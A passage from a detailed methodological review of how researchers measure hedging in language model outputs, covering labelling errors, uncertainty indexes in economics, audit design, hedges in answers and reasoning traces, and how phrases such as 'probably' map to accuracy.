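Paige and colleagues got much worse results from GPT-4o on their cartoon transcripts, with a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.61, even after showing it three examples. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so those numbers are a poor guide to current ones. Of 66 false positives that the team reviewed, 37 were hesitations such as "uh", which the human coders had decided not to count. GPT-4o may have understood the transcripts well enough but used a broader definition of a hedge than the coders did. BERT, trained on the human labels, reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93.

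A labeller can also follow a definition perfectly when the definition is wrong for the purpose. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to count expressions of uncertainty in mathematical reasoning, with instructions to include "wait" and "hmm". That is sensible for studying how a model reasons, but counting "wait" as a hedge on the final answer would be misleading, because the model may go on to find and correct its mistake.

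*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) offers a good way to deal with scope. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash one sentence and one medical finding at a time, and asked only for the hedges about that finding. With the Mozart sentence, a researcher would ask once about his birth and once about his death. The sentence would still be ambiguous, but the labeller would have to judge each claim separately. The researchers also reviewed the phrases Gemini extracted and removed "difficult to assess", because it mostly described poor images. Extracting all the phrases cost about one dollar.

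Labellers may also confuse hedged answers with abstentions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had GPT-4.1-mini sort free-form moral advice into five categories, including "no verdict". It put 40% of a validation sample in that category, while the human raters put 15–19% there. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suspect that it treated hedged advice as a refusal to judge. In a study of error rates, this mistake would remove hedged answers from the calculation.

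Using several models only partly solves these problems. *Beyond Keywords* (Trust, 2026) has several models label newspaper articles using a prompt based on Baker and colleagues' coding guide, then combines their votes. One version gives more weight to models that usually agree with the majority. Voting corrects occasional mistakes by individual models, but if most of them mistake the "may" in the Swiss sentence for a hedge, the combined label will be wrong and the weighting will favour the models that made the mistake.

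### Better labels can change what an index measures

Economists have tried replacing a word list with a classifier. Keith and colleagues first re-examined the human labels behind the economic policy uncertainty index. In the data they analysed, only 16% of the documents had more than one reader. Those readers agreed 80% of the time, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 (alpha corrects for chance agreement, much as kappa does). That is moderate agreement for labels used as the standard for judging other methods.

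Ten new readers then labeled 37 of the documents. Their labels matched the old ones in 70% of comparisons when the original readers had been unanimous, and in 50% when they had not. This suggests that some of the documents are ambiguous and that careless reading doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though the sample is small.

Next, they trained a simple classifier on the audited articles and applied it to the *New York Times* from 1987 to 2007. The resulting index had only a 0.38 correlation with a keyword index built from the same newspaper. They call this concerning for the keyword index, but the classifier also implied that between 20% and 40% of all the newspaper's articles discussed economic policy uncertainty, which is hard to believe. The economists had audited only articles that already contained economy and uncertainty words, so about 42% of the labels were positive, and the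 classifier probably learned to predict a similar share everywhere.

The classifier's index has a correlation of 0.26 with the VIX, which is between the two figures the paper gives for the keyword index, 0.15 in its text and 0.37 in a table. The correlations therefore don't show which index is better.

In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025, since revised), Hartley trained more capable language models on 7,275 of the audited articles and tested them on 1,040 others. The best model found 82% of the test articles that the readers had marked as relevant. Across the whole audit, the keywords found 45% of the relevant articles. Hartley also built monthly indexes for 2006 to 2012, using models trained only on earlier articles. The keyword index had a correlation of 0.24 with the readers' index. The best model's index had a correlation of 0.70 when Hartley counted articles above a threshold and 0.78 when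 he added up probabilities.

Hartley then used the new labels to retest a well-known finding that share prices tend to fall in months when policy uncertainty rises. With the published keyword index for 1900 to 1950, a 10% rise in uncertainty was associated with a monthly return about 0.3 percentage points lower. This relationship disappeared with the index built from the new labels.

The relationship came back when Hartley counted only articles with a negative tone, about 13% of those the model had flagged. He argues that the keywords mostly pick up alarmed coverage, while the model also finds calm reports on policy that human readers consider relevant. The relationship faded again as he raised the threshold for flagging an article, which removed much of the coverage of war and foreign affairs. The keyword index and the new one come from different newspaper archives, so the labels may not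 explain the whole difference. Still, the results within the new archive show that an index can match human readers better than the index it replaces while measuring something different.

In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) found the opposite effect on share prices. They used GPT-4o-mini to score newspaper articles from 1960 to 2025 for geopolitical risk. In a sample of 1,050 articles, a human reader rejected 13.3% of those the model had flagged, compared with a published figure of 21% for an earlier keyword index. The new index has a correlation of 0.69 with a keyword index built from the same newspapers, but its relationship with falling share prices is nearly 50% stronger. Iacoviello and Tong attribute the difference to less noise in the labels. They may be right, since the correlation between the human and AI scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 in every decade. But Hartley's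 results show that changing which articles count can also change such an estimate, so a stronger link to share prices does not prove that the labels are better.

Words can also appear together for reasons unrelated to what an index is meant to measure. The trade policy uncertainty index counts articles in which trade words and uncertainty words appear close together. Schröder (2025), in *From text to trouble* for the European Central Bank, reports that about 10% of all articles matched in April 2025. Some of them were mainly about other subjects, such as the effect of a US strike on Iran, and mentioned tariffs in passing. Schröder removed the part of the index predictable from other uncertainty measures, financial conditions and actual tariffs, which cut the 2025 spikes to 20% of their height. This probably removes too much, because if tariff threats made the stock market volatile, subtracting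 market volatility also subtracts some real uncertainty about trade.

The same problems could arise when measuring a model's hedges. A short word list finds answers that express open doubt, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". A better labeller might add thousands of answers with milder hedges, which could well have a lower error rate. The gap in error rates between hedged and unhedged answers would then shrink, even though the labels had improved and the model had not changed. Researchers can check for this by reporting separate error rates for answers that both methods label as hedged and answers that only the new method does.

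### How labelling mistakes change the gap

Suppose truly hedged answers have an error rate of h, truly unhedged answers have an error rate of u, and a labeller sorts them with some mistakes. The labeller's positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of its "hedged" labels that are right. Its negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of its "unhedged" labels that are right.

If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with whether the answers are correct, each labelled group is a simple mixture:

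Error rate of answers labelled hedged = PPV × h + (1 − PPV) × u

Error rate of answers labelled unhedged = NPV × u + (1 − NPV) × h

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

Observed gap = (h − u) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 20% are truly hedged. The error rate is 60% for hedged answers and 20% for unhedged ones, so the true gap is 40 percentage points. The labeller finds 45% of the hedges, the same recall as the keywords in Hartley's study, and wrongly flags 5% of the unhedged answers.

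| | Labelled hedged | Labelled unhedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hedged | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Truly unhedged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

PPV is 90/130, or 0.69, and NPV is 760/870, or 0.87. The gap shrinks to 40 × 0.57, or about 23 points. A direct count of the errors agrees, since 62 of the 130 answers labelled hedged are wrong (48%), as are 218 of the other 870 (25%). The AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, which would make quite informative hedges look almost useless.

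False positives considerably reduce the observed gap here. Raising recall from 45% to 82% would increase the gap to 30 points, but removing the 40 false positives and leaving recall at 45% would increase it to 35. When few answers are hedged, even a small share of the unhedged ones, if mislabelled, can make up a large part of the group labelled hedged.

Mistakes of this kind can hide a real difference but can create one only by chance, whereas mistakes that depend on whether the answer is correct can create one systematically. Suppose hedges carry no information, so that 30% of answers are wrong whether or not the model hedged. There are again 200 hedged answers in 1,000, of which 60 are wrong and 140 are right. A coder who can see the grades notices 90% of the hedges on wrong answers but only 50% of those on right answers, and never flags an unhedged answer. The coder labels 124 answers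 as hedged, and 54 of them are wrong, or 44%. Of the remaining 876, 246 are wrong, or 28%, so the coder's mistakes alone have created a gap of about 15.5 points.

Software can make the same kind of mistake without seeing any grades. If a word list counts every "may" as a hedge, it will flag many answers about law, where "may" often means permission. If the model is also bad at law, these false matches will make hedges seem to predict errors. Long answers could have a similar effect, because they contain more words that might match the list and more claims that might be wrong. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each subject, and among answers of similar length, would reduce both problems.

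### An audit for model answers

Baker and colleagues' audit can be adapted to model answers, although no published study appears to have done this in full. It could work as follows:

1. **Write a guide.** Coders try out the definition on a few hundred answers and settle the hard cases, including "likely", permission, quotations, abstentions and hedges that could cover two claims. The researchers then use new answers for the audit itself.
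2. **Sample from all the answers.** The sample has to include answers in which the labeller found no hedge. Otherwise nobody will learn how many it missed, which was the gap in the economists' audit. If hedges are rare, the researchers can include extra answers that the labeller flagged and weight the results to correct for this.
3. **Hide the grades.** The coders should not see the grade, the reference answer or the model's name. They might still recognise an error themselves, so the researchers can replace the key fact with a blank, as in "It was probably ____". A separate team grades the answers with the hedges removed, since a grader might be more lenient towards a mistake that the model had flagged as uncertain.
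4. **Code every answer twice.** The two coders work independently and in random order. The researchers report how often they agreed before any discussion, and a third coder settles the disagreements.
5. **Compare right and wrong answers.** Once the coding is finished, the researchers add the grades and calculate the labeller's recall and false positive rate separately for right and wrong answers. They repeat this for each subject and each model. If the rates are similar, they can divide the observed gap by (PPV + NPV − 1) to estimate the true one.

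The last step needs a large sample. In the 1,000-answer example, a random sample of 600 would contain about 72 hedged answers that are wrong and 48 that are right. If recall is near 45%, the difference in recall between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. An audit of that size would detect the problem if a coder noticed 90% of the hedges on wrong answers and 50% on right ones, but it could easily miss a difference of 10 points.

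If the labeller's mistakes do depend on correctness, researchers can still use the human labels to correct the result. Iacoviello and Tong describe a method by Carlson and Dell that combines a classifier's output with a human-labelled sample to remove the classifier's bias. In a simple version for hedges, suppose the labeller finds a gap of 23 points in all the answers. In the audited sample, it finds a gap of 22 points, while the human labels give 38. The labeller understates the gap by 16 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 39 points. Its margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the 16-point correction, which will be large if the audit is small.

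## Whether hedged answers are wrong more often

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi and colleagues compared the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers to factual questions. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges did carry some information. But raters found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers.

### Five models and 142 questions

The models were Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Anyone can download them, but none is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those. The researchers told each model to answer "accurately and concisely" and did not mention uncertainty, so the models hedged without being asked to. The request to be concise may have discouraged a few hedges.

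Of the 142 questions, 78 covered general knowledge, mostly trivia with some school geography. Another 28 covered clinical knowledge, 2 covered law, and 34 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception is unlikely to hedge when repeating it, so hedging may predict errors less well on the TruthfulQA questions than on ordinary ones.

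Answers counted as hedged if they used words such as "I think" or "might". The unhedged answers included both assertive ones ("definitely") and qualified ones (such as those using "likely"), so a broader definition of a hedge would count some of these as hedged.

Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers, which stopped them from choosing a prediction to fit the results. They predicted that "when a model is wrong it still sounds sure of itself", but set no threshold, so the prediction was hard to refute. They count it as supported because most errors had no hedge, but someone else could cite the extra hedging on wrong answers as evidence against it, so the numbers are more useful than the verdict. They also departed from the plan in several ways, all of which they list. For example, each rater scored about half the answers instead of all of them, and they never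 ran a planned test that asked models the same question repeatedly.

### 200 hedges among 1,169 answers

The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Unhedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40.2% |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers (128/518) and 11.1% of their right ones (72/651). Of the 200 hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with about 44% of all 1,169 answers.

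The odds of a hedge were 128 to 390 on wrong answers and 72 to 579 on right ones, a ratio of about 2.6. Sadi and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.45 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93) after adjusting for some questions and models attracting more hedges than others. Hedged answers were wrong 1.6 times as often as unhedged ones, a smaller difference than the odds ratio might suggest.

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but that does not mean it is large, because with more than a thousand answers even a fairly modest difference will produce a small p-value. Someone who checks all 200 hedged answers will find 128 errors, a worthwhile improvement on the 89 or so they would find by checking 200 answers at random. But if they then accept the other 969 answers, 40% of those will be wrong, which is hardly better than the 44% error rate across all the answers.

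The AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a random right one (with ties counting half), was 0.56. It was low partly because hedges were rare. Even if all 200 had been on wrong answers, the AUROC from hedging alone would have been only 0.69. It was also low because more than a third of the hedges were on right answers. Counting assertive words such as "definitely" lowered the AUROC slightly. It would have been 0.57 if the raters had only distinguished hedged from unhedged answers, so the few assertive answers must have been wrong slightly more often than the plain ones.

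Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its errors unhedged, compared with 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemma's lower rate doesn't prove that its hedges were better, because a model could leave no errors unhedged by hedging every answer, which would make its hedges useless.

### Questions with something missing

Hedges should be most useful on the incomplete versions of the questions, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", because a model that answers has to guess which chief the user means. These guesses were often wrong, as the error rates given earlier show.

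The models barely changed how often they hedged their mistakes. They hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Hedging doubled on right answers, from 8.2% to 16.4%, perhaps because many of these were lucky guesses. Splitting the counts by type of question shows the effect on a reader:

| | Hedged answers that were wrong | Unhedged answers that were wrong | Gap |
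|---|---|---|---|
| Complete questions | 61 of 96 (64%) | 212 of 602 (35%) | 28 points |
| Incomplete questions | 67 of 104 (64%) | 178 of 367 (49%) | 16 points |

Hedged answers were wrong equally often whether the question was complete or incomplete. Plain answers were wrong much more often when the question was incomplete, and their wording gave the reader no warning. The model named the person or thing it was assuming, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of its 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%). "Assuming you mean Geronimo" would help most users more than "probably", because they would know immediately whether the assumption was right.

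### Questions the model declines

When a model declines to answer some of the most doubtful questions, those questions drop out of the comparison because abstentions don't count towards the error rate. The remaining hedges then look less informative, even if the model identifies uncertain answers just as well.

In the earlier example of 200 answers, 24 of the 40 hedged answers and 36 of the 160 unhedged ones were wrong. Suppose the model now declines the 20 questions it is least sure about. It had hedged on all 20 and got 16 of them wrong. That leaves 20 hedged answers, 8 of them wrong.

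| | Answers all 200 | Declines 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of hedged answers | 60% | 40% |
| Error rate of unhedged answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Error rate of all attempted answers | 30% | 24.4% |
| AUROC of hedging | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The model is now safer to use, but a researcher who looked only at its hedges would conclude that it had become worse.

This matters when researchers compare a model that often guesses with one that usually declines. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses on 60% of the other 500 and the second on 4%, so the first gives 300 wrong answers and the second gives 20.

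With 20 errors, a researcher could estimate only very roughly how often the cautious model hedges its mistakes. If it hedged 5 of them, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. The comparison would also be unfair to the cautious model, because it would have declined to answer most of the questions where a hedge could have been useful.

Selection may also explain part of the result for incomplete questions. The models left a third of these questions unanswered. If their confidence was lowest on that third, the missing answers alone would have narrowed the gap between hedged and unhedged answers.

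Researchers could deal with this by asking the model for its best guess on every question it declined, then treating declining, hedging and answering plainly as three levels of doubt. In the example above, this gives an AUROC of 0.65, slightly better than the original 0.64, because the model now separates its 20 most doubtful answers from the other 20. A forced guess may differ from the answer the model would have given freely, so it makes sense to report results with and without forced guesses.

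### Hedges in reasoning traces

Many models now work through a problem in a reasoning trace before they answer. Hedges are rare in final answers but common in traces, because the model is still trying out ideas. A trace with no hedges may therefore be more informative than one with them.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, developed a score that compares expressions of doubt with signs of checking. "Maybe it's 12" is less worrying if the model goes on to verify the number. They calculate the score as follows:

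1. Four language models list words that people use when they are uncertain and words that people use when they test an answer. The researchers keep the words that most of the models list consistently, such as "possibly" for doubt and "recheck" for checking.
2. They collect 90 traces from the model they want to study, without grading the answers, and extract every phrase of up to three words that occurs in at least nine of the traces.
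3. They use software to measure how close each phrase is in meaning to the two word lists. Phrases that are clearly closer to one list join it, and the researchers discard the rest.
4. They count the hedges and checks in each new trace and calculate:

Hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6 / (2 + 1) = 2. With no checks it would score 6. Adding 1 to the number of checks prevents division by zero.

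The third step gives each model its own dictionary, which is useful because models express doubt in different ways. Building the dictionary this way requires no graded answers, so the researchers could not have favoured words that happened to appear in wrong answers.

The study covered seven models and three sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions, with 5,455 answers in total. A quarter of the traces (25.4%) contained no hedges, and 3.9% of the answers that followed them were wrong. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that about 25% of answers were wrong after a trace with at least one hedge. Predicting errors only from whether a trace contains a hedge would give an AUROC of roughly 0.63. The full ratio averages 0.75 across the 21 combinations of model and question set, and adding the model's stated confidence raises this to 0.79.

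These results look much better than the 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence*, but the models and questions were different, and a ratio with many possible values produces fewer ties than a three-way label.

The share of traces without hedges varied widely by model, with 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.3% for Qwen3 4B. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven such traces, and three of their answers were marked wrong. For Claude, Grok and Gemini, the researchers saw only the company's summary of the trace, which may leave out hedges the model wrote. Claude and Grok supplied 60% of the traces without hedges, so the 96.1% partly reflects those two models' accuracy.

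Pandey and colleagues also reread the 54 apparent errors that followed traces without hedges. They judged only 8 to be real mistakes and blamed the rest on faulty grading or ambiguous questions, which would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they did not reread the errors that followed hedged traces, and some of those must have had faulty answer keys too, so the unadjusted 96.1% is the right figure for comparing the two groups.

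An earlier study found a much weaker relationship. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, counted the share of sentences with a hedge in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 4,428 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, of which the models solved about 70%, and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, of which they solved about 9%. The correlations between hedging and correctness were:

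| | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −0.10 | −0.04 |

All four have the expected sign, but the last could be due to chance, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. The word list may partly explain why the relationships are so weak. It includes "should", "would", "often" and "almost", and "should" may not express any doubt when a model writes "x should equal 4" in the middle of a calculation.

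Individual words predicted errors better. When DeepSeek-R1 used "guess" in a trace on Omni-MATH, its accuracy was about 30%, or 0.42 times its average of 72.5%. For "probably" it was about 57%. But the 25 words most consistently associated with errors also included "four", "positions" and "structure", which are not hedges. These words may be common in problems that models find hard. DeepSeek-R1 solved 78% of the algebra problems but only 58% of the discrete mathematics problems, which often involve positions and arrangements. Differences in the type of problem could also explain some of the association between "guess" and errors.

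The researchers also tried a simple rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. The correlation between the rule's predictions and the actual grades was 0.31 on Omni-MATH and 0.22 on Humanity's Last Exam. They appear to have chosen the words using the same answers they tested the rule on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new answers.

### Explanations written on request

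Models can also hedge when they explain a decision. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's idea or pressing for reasons, and to justify each label briefly. The prompt asked for these justifications to defend a label, so they are not reasoning traces, and the models may have reached the label in some other way.

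Across 30,300 labels, tentative words such as "might" and "could" were more frequent in the justifications of wrong labels (p < 0.001). A program given only the justifications could tell right labels from wrong ones 81% of the time. However, it used all the words in them, and some of the most useful ones did not express doubt. For instance, "verbatim" was a sign that a label of "restating" was correct.

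A count of tentative words also can't distinguish a model's doubt about its label from doubt in the classroom discussion it describes. Ahtisham and colleagues present a justification of a wrong label as a case of the model revealing its uncertainty. In it, the model described a teacher clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The "might" belongs to the classroom discussion, and the model expressed no doubt about its label. If moments when teachers and students are unsure are harder to label, tentative words will predict errors even if models never express doubt about their labels.

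### Doubts after the model has settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested whether hedges in a trace reflect changes in the model's answer, as they appear to. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and its probability. Usually a single sentence raised that probability sharply, and the answer hardly changed afterwards. This sentence typically came 13–23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

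The part of the trace after the jump often looked like careful reconsideration, but it had little effect on the answer. gpt-oss-20b gave the same answer in 61% of runs when the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it.

They then counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" and "check". These were about equally common before and after the model had settled on its answer, so a reader who sees "wait" can't tell whether the model has settled on an answer yet.

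This finding weakens the most natural explanation of why hedges in traces predict errors, but it doesn't contradict the claim that they do. Scalena and colleagues measured whether the answer would change, not whether it was right. A model could settle early on a wrong answer and then express justified doubts without acting on them. To test this, researchers could count the hedges before and after the jump separately and see which count better predicts errors. They would also need to include easy questions, because Scalena and colleagues left out traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning.

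Other results suggest that the same word can mean different things in different models. *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) looked for phrases in traces that predict how much probability a model gives its final choice. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, and "double check" with lower confidence. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between words such as "wait" and correct reasoning varied with how a model had been trained, but not much with its size. A list of warning words that works for one model may therefore fail for another, which is a good reason to build a separate dictionary for each model, as Pandey and colleagues did.

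### Long traces and hard questions

Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones across four question sets, although the lengths overlapped considerably. Longer traces have more room for hedges, so a count of hedges could predict errors even if the hedges themselves carried no information about whether an answer was right.

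Trace length is a particular problem when measuring the accuracy of traces with no hedges. Suppose that every sentence has a 10% chance of containing a hedge, whatever the model is doing. A trace of 10 sentences then has a 35% chance of containing none, and a trace of 50 sentences has a chance of about 0.5%. Nearly all the traces without hedges would be short, and short traces often come from easy questions. This probably explains some of the 96.1% accuracy that *SELFDOUBT* reports for traces without hedges.

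Trace length alone can also be a very good signal. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), its AUROC was between 0.838 and 0.929 for eight models on one set of mathematics problems. On other sets of questions, the AUROC was lower for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell with trace length on Omni-MATH but not on Humanity's Last Exam.

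Length doesn't fully explain the link between hedging and errors. In *SELFDOUBT*, the average AUROC was 0.70 for length and 0.75 for the hedge-to-verify ratio, and the ratio did better in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and question set. The ratio is also less sensitive to length than a simple count of hedges, because longer traces have more checks as well as more hedges.

Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, getting 10% wrong and hedging on 10%, and 100 hard ones, getting 60% wrong and hedging on 40%. Suppose also that within each set, hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be wrong. Because the model hedges more on the hard questions, hedged answers are still wrong more often when the sets are combined: 25 of 50 (50%), compared with 45 of 150 unhedged answers (30%).

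Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that question difficulty could explain their results. The models hedged more on harder questions, with a median share of hedged sentences of about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. Difficulty can also distort comparisons based on length. David (2025) points out in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* that hard questions are overrepresented among long traces, so an analysis of only the later parts of traces covers an unusually hard set of questions.

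Hedges that pick out hard questions can help someone with a list of answers to different questions decide which ones to check. But they don't help someone choose between two answers to the same question, and it would be misleading to say that they show the model can detect its own mistakes.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is the best way to keep question difficulty from affecting the result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, generated 100 answers to each question and left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They divided the number of hedges by response length, calculated the difference between right and wrong answers for each question, and averaged the differences. In both models they examined, hedges such as "perhaps" and "might" were more frequent in the wrong answers, as were words such as "wait"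 and "alternatively".

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict correctness from the words. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that labels every answer "right" gets an F1 of 0.86 if 76% of the answers are right.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a regression to control for the question, the model and the length of the trace. On H-ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than correct ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0007). On a second task the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82, but too imprecise to rule out zero or a slight difference in the other direction.

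The results for final answers are similar. After Sadi and colleagues adjusted for differences between questions and models, the odds ratio between hedging and error was 2.45, slightly below the 2.6 from the raw counts. Hedges in their data were therefore not just a sign of hard questions, although three-quarters of the errors were in answers without hedges.

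## What chance of being right a phrase such as "probably" stands for

The comparisons so far mostly group all hedges together, but "it was almost certainly 1961" and "it might have been 1961" express very different amounts of doubt. To judge each phrase separately, researchers can assign it a probability of being right, based either on how often the model is right when it uses the phrase (its marker confidence) or on what readers take the phrase to mean.

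A model can use its phrases very consistently and still mislead people. Suppose its answers are right this often:

| | History | Biology | Law | Readers' average interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" | 65% | 65% | 65% | 92% |
| "Probably" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Someone who knows the model's record can read "almost certainly" as 65%. Most users don't know the record, so they will trust these answers far too much. A phrase can also match readers' interpretation on average but mislead them in particular subjects. If the "probably" answers were right 90% of the time in history, 70% in biology and 50% in law, the average would match readers' interpretation, but readers would trust the model too little on history and too much on law.

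### A phrase's track record

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether phrases keep the same record from one set of questions to another. For each phrase, dataset and model, they calculated:

Marker confidence = right answers containing the phrase / all answers containing the phrase

If GPT-4o writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers to medical questions and 160 of them are right, the phrase's marker confidence is 80% for that model on those questions. (A related measure, marker internal confidence, replaces accuracy with the model's intrinsic confidence.)

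The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all of which are now well behind the best models. The seven datasets were BoolQ and StrategyQA (yes/no questions on general knowledge), CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and CaseHOLD (law). The prompt told the models to include exactly one phrase expressing their confidence, so none of the hedging was spontaneous.

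Liu and colleagues split each dataset into training and test questions. They calculated marker confidence on the training questions and used it to predict accuracy on test questions, either from the same dataset or from a different one. For instance, if "fairly certain" answers are right 80% of the time in training, 78% of the time on test questions from the same dataset and 60% of the time on legal questions, the gaps that go into the expected calibration error are 2 and 20 points. These are the averages for the seven models:

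| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Calibration error of phrases, same dataset | 8.2% |
| Calibration error of phrases, different dataset | 17.7% |
| Calibration error of stated percentages | 16.6% |
| Correlation between rankings of phrases on two datasets | 0.21 |
| Correlation between a phrase's accuracy and the model's accuracy on each dataset | 0.76 |
| Variation in one phrase's accuracy across datasets | 23.4% |
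| Variation between phrases within one dataset | 19.8% |

The 8.2% is not a fair basis for preferring phrases to percentages, because Liu and colleagues used graded answers to work out what chance of being right each phrase stood for but took the percentages at face value. A low error within a dataset also doesn't prove that the phrases carry information, since a model that wrote "fairly certain" after every answer would get an error close to zero.

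Within a dataset, the error was highest for MMLU (16.0%) and StrategyQA (14.4%), which Liu and colleagues attribute to the variety of subjects these datasets cover. That explanation is doubtful because BoolQ and CommonsenseQA, which they leave out of this comparison, also cover many subjects, yet the overall average implies an error of only about 2% for them. StrategyQA has only 229 test questions, so chance probably accounts for some of its error.

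The last four measures leave out any phrase that a model used fewer than ten times on a dataset. Liu and colleagues put the margin of error for ten answers at about 23 percentage points, but they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with minimums of 50 and 100 answers.

They ranked the phrases each model used on two datasets by accuracy and calculated how similar the two rankings were. The average correlation was only 0.21, so if answers with "likely" are right more often than answers with "fairly certain" on medical questions, the reverse may well be true on legal ones. The highest correlation for any model was 0.37, for Qwen2.5 32B. Raising the minimum to 100 answers per phrase left the average at 0.21. With that many answers, each phrase's measured accuracy is still off by about 4 points by chance, but the phrases typically differ in accuracy by about twice that,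 so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a low correlation.

The correlation of 0.76 means that a phrase's accuracy tends to be lower on harder datasets. Some of this correlation is automatic, because if a model writes "highly likely" in most of its answers, the accuracy of those answers largely determines its overall accuracy. This may be one reason the correlation rose to 0.87 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases with at least 50 answers.

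The two measures of variation are perhaps the most informative. Each is a standard deviation divided by an average, so a phrase with an average accuracy of 75% and a variation of 23.4% would typically be about 18 points above or below its average. With a minimum of 100 answers, a phrase's accuracy varied by 23.9% across datasets, while accuracy varied by only 12.2% across phrases within a dataset. For these common phrases, a user would learn more about the risk of error from the dataset a question came from than from the phrase the model chose.

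Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely using phrases with very low accuracy. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a phrase whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. But a model that gives the answer it rates most likely should rarely need such phrases. Three of the datasets have yes/no questions, where a model that rates its answer 10% likely to be right should give the other answer. Even with four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time.

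More accurate models used phrases more consistently. Across the seven models, the correlation between accuracy and the variation in how often answers using a given phrase were right was −0.88. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that current models may use phrases more consistently than these did.

### Whether a phrase should keep one error rate

Readers need a phrase to mean the same chance of being right on every subject. A reader who asks a chatbot about a tax rule doesn't know whether tax questions are easy or hard for that model. If "probably" means a 90% chance on easy subjects and a 50% chance on hard ones, the reader has to know how hard the subject is before the word is useful, which is much of what the reader needed to learn from the hedge.

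On the other hand, even a model that judges its own chances perfectly can't give a broad phrase a fixed error rate. Suppose a model writes "probably" whenever its chance of being right is between 50% and 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose these answers all have a chance of either 85% or 55%:

| | Answers with an 85% chance | Answers with a 55% chance | Expected accuracy of "probably" |
|---|---|---|---|
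| Easy dataset | 80 | 20 | 79% |
| Hard dataset | 20 | 80 | 61% |

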